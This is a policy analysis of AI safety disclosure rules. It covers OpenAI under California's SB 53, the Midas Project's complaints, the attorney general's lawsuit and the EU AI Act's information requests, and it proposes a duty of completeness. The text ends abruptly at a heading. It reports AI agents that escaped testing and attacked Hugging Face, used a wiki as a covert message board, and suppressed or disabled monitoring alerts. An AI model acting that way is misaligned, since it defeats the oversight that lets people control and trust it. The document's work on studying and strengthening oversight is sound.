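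The October 2025 restructuring changed ownership more than access to information. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, held about 26% of the new for-profit company, and all its directors except the chair of the safety committee also sat on the company's board. Under an agreement with California's attorney general, the chair may attend the company's board meetings and see the AI safety information its directors receive. This prevents the company from sharing safety information with its own board but withholding it from him. The agreement would not have helped with the test in India, because the executives had not mentioned it to any board.

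## OpenAI's safety reports and California's law, 2026

OpenAI's directors had to work out for themselves which safety facts they were missing. Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has also required the company to disclose certain facts to the public and the state. By November, a watchdog group had twice accused OpenAI of breaking that law, and the state's attorney general had sued the company under two older laws. OpenAI disputes the accusations.

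### What SB 53 requires

The law covers "frontier" models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Its strictest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Most of these duties concern "catastrophic risk", a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The incident must involve the model helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

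Under the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a large developer must:

- "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and publish any material change within 30 days with a justification;
- publish a report with each new or substantially modified frontier model, summarising the risk assessments it did under the framework, their results and how far outside evaluators were involved;
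- send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses;
- report a "critical safety incident" to that office within 15 days of discovering it, and alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

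The law also bans any "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk or how the developer manages it. For large developers, the ban also covers statements about whether they follow their own framework. The ban exempts statements "made in good faith" that were "reasonable under the circumstances". The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, less than 0.2% of any large developer's annual revenue. Only the attorney general can sue to collect it.

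California's law also prohibits misleading statements, so a true statement can break it, unlike the statute in *Thompson*. Silence still doesn't count as a statement, but developers must publish test results with each model, so withholding some results can also break the law. That duty covers only assessments done under a framework that the developer writes.

The good-faith exception protects only statements. A developer that fails to comply with its own framework commits a separate violation, even if it sincerely misread the framework.

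Lawmakers had softened the bill before passing it. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million, added the good-faith exception, and limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm. They also moved assessments of internally used models from public reports to the confidential summaries. The public therefore gets a report when a company releases a model to others, but not when its own staff start using a stronger one.

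Large developers must also let employees who work on these risks raise concerns anonymously inside the company, and must share the concerns with officers and directors every quarter. If a concern accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing, the company does not have to share it with that person. Such a channel might have suited Sutskever, who wanted to keep his memo from Altman.

### The safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex

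In early February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. Altman said it was the first rated "high" for cybersecurity under the Preparedness Framework, the company's scale for deciding what precautions a model needs. The rating meant the model could potentially help someone do significant harm through cyberattacks.

The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of releasing the model without safeguards that the framework required at that rating. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, describes these as protections against the model itself, meant to stop it from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. The two sides disagree about when the framework requires them:

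- The Midas Project reads it as requiring the safeguards for any model rated high for cybersecurity.
- OpenAI reads it as requiring them only if the high rating occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods.

OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify its intent in the safety report released with the model. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that the wording didn't look ambiguous to him. Encode co-sponsored SB 53, so it has an interest in seeing the law enforced.

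Even on OpenAI's reading, the company had to show that the model lacked long-range autonomy. A spokesperson said that the model "did not demonstrate" this ability, based on proxy tests and the judgment of internal experts. OpenAI also said it had no definitive way to measure it. If the proxy tests are weak, both statements can be true of a model that has long-range autonomy. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

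OpenAI later described a more cautious practice in the framework it published in May. It wrote that it had sometimes treated a model as crossing a threshold because it could not rule out that the model did. Under that approach, OpenAI could skip the safeguards for a model that had not demonstrated autonomy only if the tests were good enough to rule autonomy out.

The timing of the clarification is awkward for OpenAI, because the company explained its reading of the rule in the same report that relied on that reading. The NSA also relied on a convenient reading of the word "archived", but the surveillance court did not learn of it for years. OpenAI published its reading when it released the model, which let the Midas Project challenge it within days.

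SB 53 required OpenAI to publish the modified framework and justify the change if the clarification had altered it, but OpenAI had nothing further to publish if the clarification only explained what the framework had always meant. The attorney general's office told Nolan it could not confirm or deny any investigation.

### Two frameworks and a missing category

By September the dispute had moved to OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company had published in May 2026. The document identifies itself as the framework that SB 53 requires. It also serves as OpenAI's public safety summary under the European Union's code of practice for AI, which lets regulators request more information from the company. OpenAI also continued to use its older Preparedness Framework.

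| | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | OpenAI's own approach to the most serious risks, which may go beyond the law | Meeting the baseline requirements of AI laws |
| Models covered | Does not depend on legal computing thresholds | Models that meet the Californian or European legal definitions |
| Ratings | Include "high" and "critical" | Tiers 1 to 3 |
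| Loss of control | No assessment, according to the Midas Project | One of four risk categories |

The other three categories in the new framework are cyber offence, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Loss of control means people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. At Tier 1, a model can finish complex tasks but deceives people only in narrow situations designed to elicit deception. At Tier 2, it does sustained work about as well as a human expert and can reliably evade several methods of detection. At Tier 3, it outperforms the best experts on most complex projects, and monitoring cannot reliably show whether it is escaping control.

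A partner state would want to know which tier a new model belongs in, but assigning one takes judgment because each tier combines skill with the ability to deceive. For example, a model that works like an expert but is poor at evading detection does not clearly belong in Tier 1 or Tier 2.

OpenAI released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full model in July and GPT-6 Astra in early September. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI assigned none of them a tier in any category. Their system cards, the safety reports that come with new models, used the Preparedness Framework instead. On 14 September the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times during the year. The maximum penalty for three violations is $3 million.

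OpenAI told *Fortune* it was "confident" in its compliance. It called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach and said the newer document explains how its practices "align with specific regulatory requirements".

The new framework's wording is softer than the accusation suggests. OpenAI writes that it estimates risks with tiers "where appropriate and practicable", whereas *Fortune* reported that it had committed to assigning each new model a tier in every category. OpenAI sets out no tiers for harmful manipulation, which it thinks is better addressed by monitoring after release, so a missing tier there is hard to describe as a broken promise. It calls most of the loss-of-control tiers "exploratory".

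The Midas Project has a stronger case on loss of control. OpenAI writes that it "currently" estimates the severity and probability of harm from this risk. It says it reviews the tiers for each category when deciding whether to accept the remaining risk, and documents the results in a report on the model. SB 53 requires a public summary of such results. If OpenAI assessed loss of control for GPT-6 Astra and did not publish the result anywhere, it omitted something the law requires. If it made no assessment, it had no result to omit, but was not doing what its framework describes. Outsiders cannot tell which happened, as with Dye's silent manager.

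OpenAI's reply suggests another possibility: its Preparedness Framework reports may already contain the required information under different labels. This is fairly plausible for cybersecurity. OpenAI rated Astra "critical", its highest level, which according to Forlini means that a model can carry out advanced cyberattacks autonomously. Tier 3 for cyber offence describes much the same ability, so a reader could translate one rating into the other. By publishing the rating, OpenAI also showed that it was willing to release alarming news about its own product. But if the older framework doesn't assess loss of control, readers have no rating to translate for that risk.

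The change of framework may also make the law harder to enforce against OpenAI. The February accusation was based on treating the Preparedness Framework as binding under SB 53. Since May, OpenAI could argue that only the newer, softer document is binding, while it publishes its results under the older one. A critic could answer that OpenAI describes the two documents as together setting out its practices. An agreement with an AGI project could avoid this argument by requiring each report to use the binding document's categories and give a reason for any left blank.

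### What counts as a reportable incident

In July 2026, during a test of experimental OpenAI models, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little human direction) attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI announced the attack on 21 July, calling it an "unprecedented cyber incident", and published a technical report on 26 August.

Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that OpenAI said the incident had not affected customer data, while Hugging Face said the intruders had accessed five customer datasets. Both statements can be true if OpenAI meant its own customers. Someone who read only OpenAI's statement could easily conclude that neither company's customers were affected, although OpenAI did acknowledge that its models had compromised Hugging Face's systems.

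It is unclear whether SB 53 required OpenAI to report the attack to the state. The law recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), or alters or steals them, and this results in death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, which causes death or injury;
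- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk, and not in a test designed to bring out that behaviour.

No account of the Hugging Face attack mentions deaths or injuries, so the duty to report would probably depend on the rule about deception. Lawyers could dispute whether the agents deceived OpenAI and whether a cybersecurity test is "designed to elicit" deception. The public cannot check whether OpenAI filed a report, because the law exempts these reports from public records requests. The Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymised totals starting in January 2027.

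OpenAI's framework describes an internal plan for deciding what to report in two steps. Staff first judge whether an event is an AI safety incident, using definitions "optimized for operational decision-making". They then analyse whether any law or voluntary commitment calls for an outside report. If so, the company reports "within the required deadlines", which in California means the 15 days or 24 hours in SB 53. A broad internal definition is sensible, because staff should look into minor events too. But an overseer who sees only the events that pass the second step does not know how many passed the first. The project in the opening example used the same kind of gap when it filed a stolen password under "configuration fault".

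The 15-day reporting period starts when a developer discovers an incident. A company with weak monitoring discovers fewer incidents, so it has fewer to report and can truthfully say that it met every deadline.

OpenAI has published some incidents without waiting for a legal ruling on whether it must. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that the company disclosed six more on 16 September and began introducing a new internal process for reporting safety issues. The title of CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior* quotes the description of what the models had done. OpenAI's list could include events that harmed nobody and that SB 53 would not cover. The voluntary process is wider than the law in this respect, but its weakness is that OpenAI chooses what to include.

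By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had resigned and called the company's culture "broken", Digital Market Reports wrote that month. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when needed. Robinson's remark matters because he knew how the company produced the reports, but it is a criticism of how people work, not an allegation that OpenAI put a false statement in a safety report or left out a test result.

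### The attorney general's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation of OpenAI in September and served the company with a subpoena on the 30th. On 16 November he sued the OpenAI Foundation and the for-profit company, OpenAI Group. Much of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* is about disclosure. Bonta makes the allegations "on information and belief", a legal phrase for claims that a plaintiff expects to prove but may not know first-hand.

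Bonta calls two sets of OpenAI's assurances misleading. OpenAI told users and the public that it had appropriate safeguards throughout development, including robust monitoring and test environments secure enough to keep models from causing damage outside them. It also said it ran its experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight. Bonta alleges that OpenAI never set up the continuous monitoring its own Preparedness Framework called for, according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026).

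He also alleges that OpenAI had reason to doubt those assurances, because it knew that its models could take "destructive, deceptive, and adversarial actions" to finish a task and, for experiments, it deliberately removed safeguards that it keeps in its public products. Removing them can be justified, because testers learn little about whether a model could carry out an attack if it refuses to attempt one. But it makes the assurances about monitoring and secure test environments more important, since those are the protections that remain.

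Bonta writes that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had left the test environment. If OpenAI missed the signs, its assurances may have been sincere but wrong, as some of the NSA's may have been. But if staff saw the signs and the company kept giving the same assurances, it was knowingly misleading people. Under a test like SB 53's, even a sincere statement would need to have been reasonable.

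OpenAI says it learned of the attack days later from Hugging Face. If so, it could not have disclosed the attack sooner. But about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, so its failure to notice suggests that oversight was not constant.

Bonta alleges that after the attack, OpenAI told his office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. If both figures count the same kind of event, the public knew of at most a third of them. The figures may count different things, because OpenAI could reasonably use a wider definition when answering an investigator than when deciding what to publish. A list of the incidents with the definition used would settle this, but Bonta says OpenAI refused to give him detailed information about all of them. The number was still useful to him because,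 as with a test register, an overseer who knows that more than 80 events exist can ask about the ones he hasn't seen.

Bonta describes the company's answers to his subpoenas as "just a smattering of publicly available information", some blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. A court may judge the company less harshly, because he sued less than seven weeks after serving the September subpoena and companies often negotiate what they must hand over. The company at least refused openly, so Bonta knows what to ask a judge for.

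The complaint's title page cites two laws, neither of which is SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the other law allows the state to act against a public nuisance. The Unfair Competition Law allows a penalty of $2,500 per violation for each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by both defendants, the total would be $400,000. It could be far higher if the court counted each misleading statement, or each person who relied on one. Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, reports that Bonta also wants money returned to those who lost it through OpenAI's practices. Bonta is asking for court orders to change those practices and for any profits they produced, which could matter more to OpenAI than the penalties.

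*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri responded that the suit singles out the company over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. OpenAI says it has published a detailed technical report and a separate independent one, notified the organisations affected, strengthened its safeguards, and created a framework for identifying and disclosing cases in which models act against its instructions or goals. It says it will keep working constructively with Bonta's office.

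These steps are good evidence against the charge that OpenAI hid the incident once it knew about it. They do not answer the charge about its earlier assurances, which depends on what the company said and knew before July. The same problem at other laboratories would help OpenAI answer that charge only if those laboratories gave similar assurances and had equally good reason to believe them.

Boone notes that Bonta's complaint also cites OpenAI's own report, from early October, that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. A company that expects its admissions to be cited in a lawsuit has a reason to make fewer of them. A duty to disclose that applies to all developers weakens that reason, because a company then also risks a penalty for staying silent.

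### Disclosure and conduct

Some of the accusations against OpenAI concern what the company did, and would apply even if it had disclosed everything. Others concern only what it reported. Several could belong to either group, depending on facts that outsiders do not have.

| Accusation | Omission, framing or conduct | What would help settle it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex without required safeguards | Conduct | How OpenAI had applied the rule before |
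| OpenAI read its rule in a way that made the safeguards unnecessary | Framing, if it chose the reading to suit the release | When it adopted that reading |
| OpenAI published no loss-of-control tier for GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra | Omission if it made an assessment, conduct if it did not | Any assessment dated before the release |
| OpenAI gave misleading assurances about monitoring and secure testing | Half-truth or false statement | What the people who approved the wording knew |
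| OpenAI disclosed 27 incidents publicly and more than 80 to investigators | Omission, unless the definitions differ | The full list of incidents and both definitions |
| OpenAI withheld details from the attorney general | Open refusal | The subpoenas and OpenAI's objections |
| OpenAI tested dangerous models without adequate protection | Conduct | Technical records of the tests |
| OpenAI's culture was "broken" | Conduct | Testimony from other staff |

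## What a duty of completeness should require

Several of the accusations against OpenAI depend on whether any rule required the company to report what it left out. A duty of completeness would settle much of that argument, because it would hold whoever is reporting responsible for omissions as well as statements. The European Union already has a limited version in its AI Act, which lets the European Commission question the makers of general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, and fine them for incomplete answers.

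### The European power to ask

The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. *Article 91*, as published by the European Commission, lets it demand the documents the Act requires developers to draw up, plus anything else it needs to judge whether they comply. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information sought, set a deadline and state the possible fines. A company may answer through its lawyers, but it remains fully responsible if the answer is "incomplete, incorrect or misleading".

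Those three words cover omissions, false statements and half-truths. But an answer can be incomplete only in relation to a question, so the AI Office still has to ask good questions, as the lawyer who questioned Samuel Bronston needed to. The European Commission's text of *Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, that would be €1.5 billion, compared with $1 million per violation under California's SB 53. The Commission must show that the company acted intentionally or negligently, so it can fine a company for a careless omission.

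Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the first requests were titled "Simple request for information". In EU competition law, a company may decline to answer a simple request and risks a fine only if its answer is incorrect or misleading, while a binding decision obliges it to answer in full. Article 91 of the AI Act makes no such distinction. Under it, the developer "shall supply" the information, and Article 101 allows a fine for failing to comply, so ignoring even a "simple" request looks risky. The Commission does need a formal decision to access a model itself.

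### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first requests for information on 24 August to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). Most of the questions concerned safety and copyright, and The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) describes the requests as a preliminary step before any formal investigation. The requests went mainly to companies that were not already in informal talks with the AI Office (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). In mid-September the Commission had not said whether OpenAI or Anthropic had received one.

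The Commission was already talking to OpenAI and Anthropic. *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls such dialogue the Commission's "first tool of choice" and reserves formal powers for cases in which dialogue is not enough. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating the two companies over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three organisations. According to the summary of the Euronews report in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests.

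Neither Bot Mutiny nor *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) gives the AI Office's reason. The companies may have left something out, or they may have answered different questions from the ones the AI Office had in mind. Later, in November, the Commission asked both companies how many incidents had happened, where the EU was affected and what they had changed in response, according to a press report summarised by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. If the documents the companies volunteered had included a full count of incidents, the Commission would probably not have needed to ask for one.

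### Models that nobody has released

Both incidents happened during testing, and lawyers dispute whether the Act covers testing. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market", as reproduced in Springlex's *Article 101 Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing. An unnamed Commission official replied that the Commission won't enforce the Act during the testing phase, but can once a model escapes and affects the EU market. Bot Mutiny reports that the Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

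The wording favours Scannell when a company has never released the model. But the Commission may still be able to get answers, even if it could not fine the company for the escape. Article 91 covers any information necessary to assess whether a developer complies, and a developer's failure to contain its experimental models is some evidence of how securely it handles the ones it sells.

The duty of completeness should cover every model from the day its training begins. An AGI project might never release its most powerful model, so partner states' right to information should not depend on a release.

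### False statements, half-truths and silence in three sets of rules

The EU's Code of Practice is voluntary, but most developers of the most advanced models have signed it. Signatories send the AI Office a report on each such model. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires a public report with each new model, confidential summaries of risk assessments every three months, and notice of critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Connecticut's SB 5 requires large developers to give their own officers and directors a quarterly summary of anonymous staff warnings about catastrophic risk. *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk* (Pao, Brien and Quinn, 2026) is the source for both state laws.

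| | False statement | Half-truth | Pure omission |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU model reports | Finable as "incorrect" | Finable as "misleading" | Finable as "incomplete" |
| RAISE Act | Banned in filings to the state, if material | Banned in filings to the state, if material | Outside that ban, but failing to file a required report breaks a separate duty |
| SB 5 | Only indirectly, as evidence in a fraud case | Only indirectly, as evidence in a fraud case | Failing to give directors the summary breaks the law |

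The EU entries need a qualification because the Code has no fines of its own, and Article 101 mentions incomplete information in the same clause as requests under Article 91. A company could argue that the clause doesn't cover a report it filed without a request. The Commission could avoid this argument by formally requesting the same report.

SB 5 gives outsiders nothing directly, but it creates a record that can contradict a company's public statements. Pao and colleagues illustrate this with Cruise, a driverless-car company owned by General Motors. In October 2023 one of Cruise's cars hit a pedestrian and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise publicly suggested that the car had stopped on impact and did not mention the dragging. The full account became public only after California suspended Cruise's permit. Investors sued, and in March 2025 a federal court let key claims proceed after comparing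 Cruise's public statements with the regulatory record.

The same court rejected claims over the phrase "fully driverless" because reasonable investors would have understood it to mean only that no safety driver sat in the car. It allowed claims over "Level 4 autonomy", which has a technical definition in an industry standard. Pao and colleagues therefore advise companies to prefer plain, non-technical language in public, since it is harder to measure against a definition. This is sensible legal advice, and it gives overseers a good reason to define the terms that a report must use.

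The British government has proposed a broader duty for public officials. Its Public Office (Accountability) Bill, introduced in September 2025, would require officials to volunteer relevant information to inquiries and investigations, and would make intentional or reckless breaches a crime. The bill is known as the Hillsborough Law, after the 1989 stadium disaster in which 97 people were fatally injured and which the police blamed on the fans. In January 2026, the government postponed the bill's next stage in the House of Commons after bereaved families objected to a proposal that would have given the heads of the intelligence services control over what their officers disclosed. Partner states would face the same difficulty if the director of a secret AGI project could decide which of its staff may speak to them.

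### Required topics

The duty could start with a list of topics that every quarterly report must cover, with the project writing "none" wherever it has nothing to report. Macquarie's investors could not sue over silence alone because the silence did not make any statement misleading. A written "none" is a statement, so a project with something to hide would have to disclose it or lie. Reports should also allow "not assessed" as a separate answer. Otherwise a project could write "none" for a danger it had never tested for, and its overseers would think it had tested and found nothing.

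Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, propose a list for models that developers use for sensitive internal work, such as AI research, producing training data or maintaining core systems. They deliberately include models that the public can also use, because a developer could otherwise drop a model from its internal reports by releasing it. Their topics include:

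- **Capabilities:** how internal models relate to public ones, how they score on tests of AI research ability, and what share of internal computing goes to running them.
- **Usage:** what tasks the models do, how long they work without human steering, and what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews.
- **Safety measures:** how staff monitor the models, and whether they have tried to make a model fool the monitors.
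- **Governance:** which uses the developer prohibits, who has access, and how it plans to respond to worrying behaviour.

Charnock and colleagues suggest measuring the use of computing as an average over the month before publication. A project could lower that figure by timing its work, much as Lehman lowered its reported leverage at the end of a quarter. If internal models took 80% of the computing in July and August but 20% in September, the project could report 20%, although the average for the quarter was 60%. Partner states should ask for the quarterly average and the peak.

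An AGI project's list should also include the number of evaluations begun, every model version that existed during the quarter, and every event in which a model used access that nobody had given it. Describing events by what the model did would prevent framing by category, because the project couldn't omit a model's theft of a password by calling it a "configuration fault". Since no list anticipates everything, the form should end with a question about what else a reasonable overseer would want to know.

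### Contrary evidence and corrections

A project's report to its overseers can cover every topic and still mention only the evidence that suits the project. To prevent such half-truths, a duty of completeness should require the report to include the strongest evidence against each of its main conclusions. If staff write that a model cannot help anyone make a biological weapon, they should also list the tests that suggested it could, say who in the project disagreed, and explain why they discounted those views.

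The surveillance court already required applications to include all material facts, yet FBI agents left out Carter Page's denials because they did not think them important. Specific questions leave less room for that kind of judgment. An agent can sincerely believe an application is fair as a whole, but would find it harder to answer "none" to the question "What has the suspect said that contradicts this?"

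A report can also become misleading after the project sends it. Boeing's reason for leaving MCAS out of the manual was true until the company redesigned the system. A duty to correct reports within a fixed time prevents a project from relying on outdated statements. It also requires the project to disclose a stronger model that finishes training two days after the reporting date.

The EU requires developers of the most advanced models to report serious incidents "without undue delay" but does not set a number of days. OpenAI confirmed publicly on 5 September that its agents had used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board. Two days later the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report, but a spokesman would not say when it had arrived. Cornelißen cites reporting that OpenAI's leaders had known about the episode for weeks. Without a fixed deadline or a known filing date,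 outsiders cannot tell whether the company was late.

Partner states could give the project 72 hours to disclose a fact that might change one of the report's conclusions and 15 days to disclose any other, borrowing New York's and California's deadlines for incidents. The deadline should run from when the responsible staff learn the fact, since the project would otherwise gain by keeping its managers uninformed. Each correction should quote the sentence it replaces, because a reader could easily overlook the significance of a letter headed "Clarification", the title the US government gave its correction in 2011.

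The EU's procedural rules, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), let the Commission reopen a case it closed based on incomplete, incorrect or misleading information. Partner states could likewise make any approval lapse if the project obtained it with an incomplete report.

### One summary, one text and a reason for every gap

The same regulation contains a useful defence against burying information in volume. When the Commission sends a company its preliminary findings, the company's written reply must be "correct, complete and not misleading", well structured, and no longer than 50 pages. At the permitted maximum of 4,700 characters a page, that is roughly 40,000 words. Annexes do not count towards the limit if they serve only as evidence and are proportionate in number and length. The limit does not apply to ordinary answers under Article 91.

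An AGI project could submit one summary of the same length, with an index to the annexes and marks beside everything that has changed since the previous report. Such marks would have helped the Security Council's elected members read Iraq's 12,000-page declaration. The summary should describe each model in one place, so that no reader has to piece the description together from scattered documents, as the FAA had to with MCAS. Partner states should also treat a material fact as undisclosed if it appears only in an annex, so that the project can't defend itself by citing a page deep in the annexes.

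Some material will have to stay secret. The Commission can require a company to justify each claim of confidentiality and to provide a short, non-confidential description of each redacted passage. If the company does not, the Commission may treat the material as not confidential. An AGI project might write: "Two pages withheld: results of a test for help with making pathogens, because the method would help an attacker." The partner states would learn that the result exists and could ask to read it under supervision, which stops the project from using legitimate secrecy to hide bad news.

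Every partner state should receive the same core text. Otherwise a project could inform one partner and not another, as Boeing did with two FAA offices. If some partners may see secret annexes that others may not, the common index should still list those annexes for everyone. Governments could then find discrepancies by comparing documents, without needing AI experts. A common text would also avoid a problem with the Quebec Agreement, under which British scientists could learn only about the sections they worked on.

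### A named officer

One senior officer should certify that the report is complete. Under EU rules, a company's answers must already come from people legally authorized to represent it, and documents in formal proceedings need electronic signatures. But a signature shows only who sent the report. An officer can sign in good faith without knowing what is missing, as with the certificates that American finance law requires.

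The Code of Practice partly addresses this. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a developer must assign four responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the management works. It must also give the people assigned enough resources, including access to information.

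In an AGI project, the manager responsible for the risk could certify the report and attach a record of which team leaders they asked, what they asked and what each leader replied. A manager who never asked could not then plead ignorance, and any false answer from a team leader would be in writing. Such a record would also have forced the NSA's lawyers and engineers to discover that they meant different things by the same words.

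Under these rules, the September report would have had to state that the project began ten tests and four came out positive, that a model used an administrator's password in August, and that a much stronger model was close to finishing its training. The staff could still argue that the current model was safe, but they would have to present the four results alongside that argument. If the project preferred not to run a test, the duty would require it only to write "not assessed", and the partner states would then know what to demand next.

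### Objections

**Materiality is vague.** A project will tend to resolve doubts about what matters in its own favour. The list of topics avoids most of this problem because the project must answer every item, however minor it thinks the answer is. For matters not on the list, partner states can set numerical thresholds, as Ernst & Young did when it treated a change of 0.1 in Lehman's leverage as material. They can also require a one-line entry for each matter that staff considered and left out, and examine a sample of the entries. A project that made a reasonable decision and recorded its reasons would have a good defence against a charge of negligence.

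A fine for incompleteness gives lawyers a reason to send everything. Before its powers took effect, the AI Office had 140 staff, 40 of whom worked on safety (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). Suppose 30 companies each sent it a report every quarter, and the safety staff split the reading evenly. Each person would have about 38 pages to read per quarter if the reports ran to 50 pages each, but 30,000 if they ran to 40,000. The page limit and the rule about annexes are therefore as important as the fine, because without them a duty of completeness could leave overseers worse informed.

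**Secrets may leak.** This is the most serious objection to giving every partner the same text. If ten partner states each have a 5% chance of leaking it in a given year, and the leaks are independent, the chance of at least one leak that year is about 40%. Charnock and colleagues also point out that details of a developer's safeguards could help a misaligned model (one that pursues goals its developers did not intend) evade those safeguards.

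The project should write the core text on the assumption that it will leak. The text can report that a monitor failed a test without explaining how to defeat the monitor. For such details, Charnock and colleagues suggest confidentiality agreements and non-public reports to regulators. Another model is the EU's procedure, in which a company under investigation normally sees other parties' confidential documents only through named outside lawyers and experts, sometimes only at the Commission's premises. These arrangements reduce the risk of leaks but also slow the overseer down, and a project could exploit the delay by classifying too much.

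**Staff may stop writing things down.** Pao and colleagues warn that internal reports on catastrophic risk could later help plaintiffs show that a company knew its public statements were false. An employee who hears this from a lawyer might raise the next concern by telephone. Partner states can protect factual records by requiring the project's computers to log every training run and evaluation automatically, and by treating a missing log as an offence in itself. Logs do not capture what people think the results mean, and no rule can force someone to write down a doubt. The partner states could at least agree to penalise a project only for failing to pass on a worry that an employee recorded, never for the worry itself. Some candid discussion would probably still go unrecorded.

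**A fine may not deter a dominant project.** If the AI Office had a one-in-ten chance of discovering an omission, a fine of 3% of turnover would cost a company 0.3% of turnover on average, which may be far less than the value of staying ahead. A government project might have no turnover, so the EU's formula would cap its fine at €15 million, and the partner states might have to pay it.

The EU has stronger powers in reserve. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that in the most extreme cases the Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model. In urgent cases it can also keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings. These powers would have little effect on a project that uses its model only internally.

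Partner states would have more influence over what the project needs to continue, such as money, chips, electricity and permission to start the next training run. They could agree to provide each instalment of these only after they receive a complete, certified report. Nobody would have to prove intent or vote for a punishment, and governments are more likely to carry out a threat to delay the project by a few weeks than a threat to close it. They would have to agree on this at the outset, because a project with its own revenue and chips no longer needs the instalments.

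## Which independent checks could reveal an omission

Partner states can withhold money or chips over an incomplete report only if they can tell that it is incomplete. The project writes the report, chooses the annexes and certifies the result, so its overseers need to check the report against evidence the project did not select. Inspectors found such evidence in the sales records of the companies that supplied Iraq's growth medium, and in dust from North Korea's glove boxes.

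A model on public sale produces outside evidence without anyone asking for it, including user reports, independent research, press coverage and scrutiny by competitors (Kwon and Casper, 2026, *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*). A model that only the developer's staff use produces none of these, and outsiders may not know that it exists. Such models often have fewer safeguards and more access, such as permission to change code or start training runs. California and New York both require confidential summaries of the risks from internal use, but Kwon and Casper found that neither law provides an independent way to verify the summaries.

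An internal model still needs chips, electricity and staff, and any of these can reveal it.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

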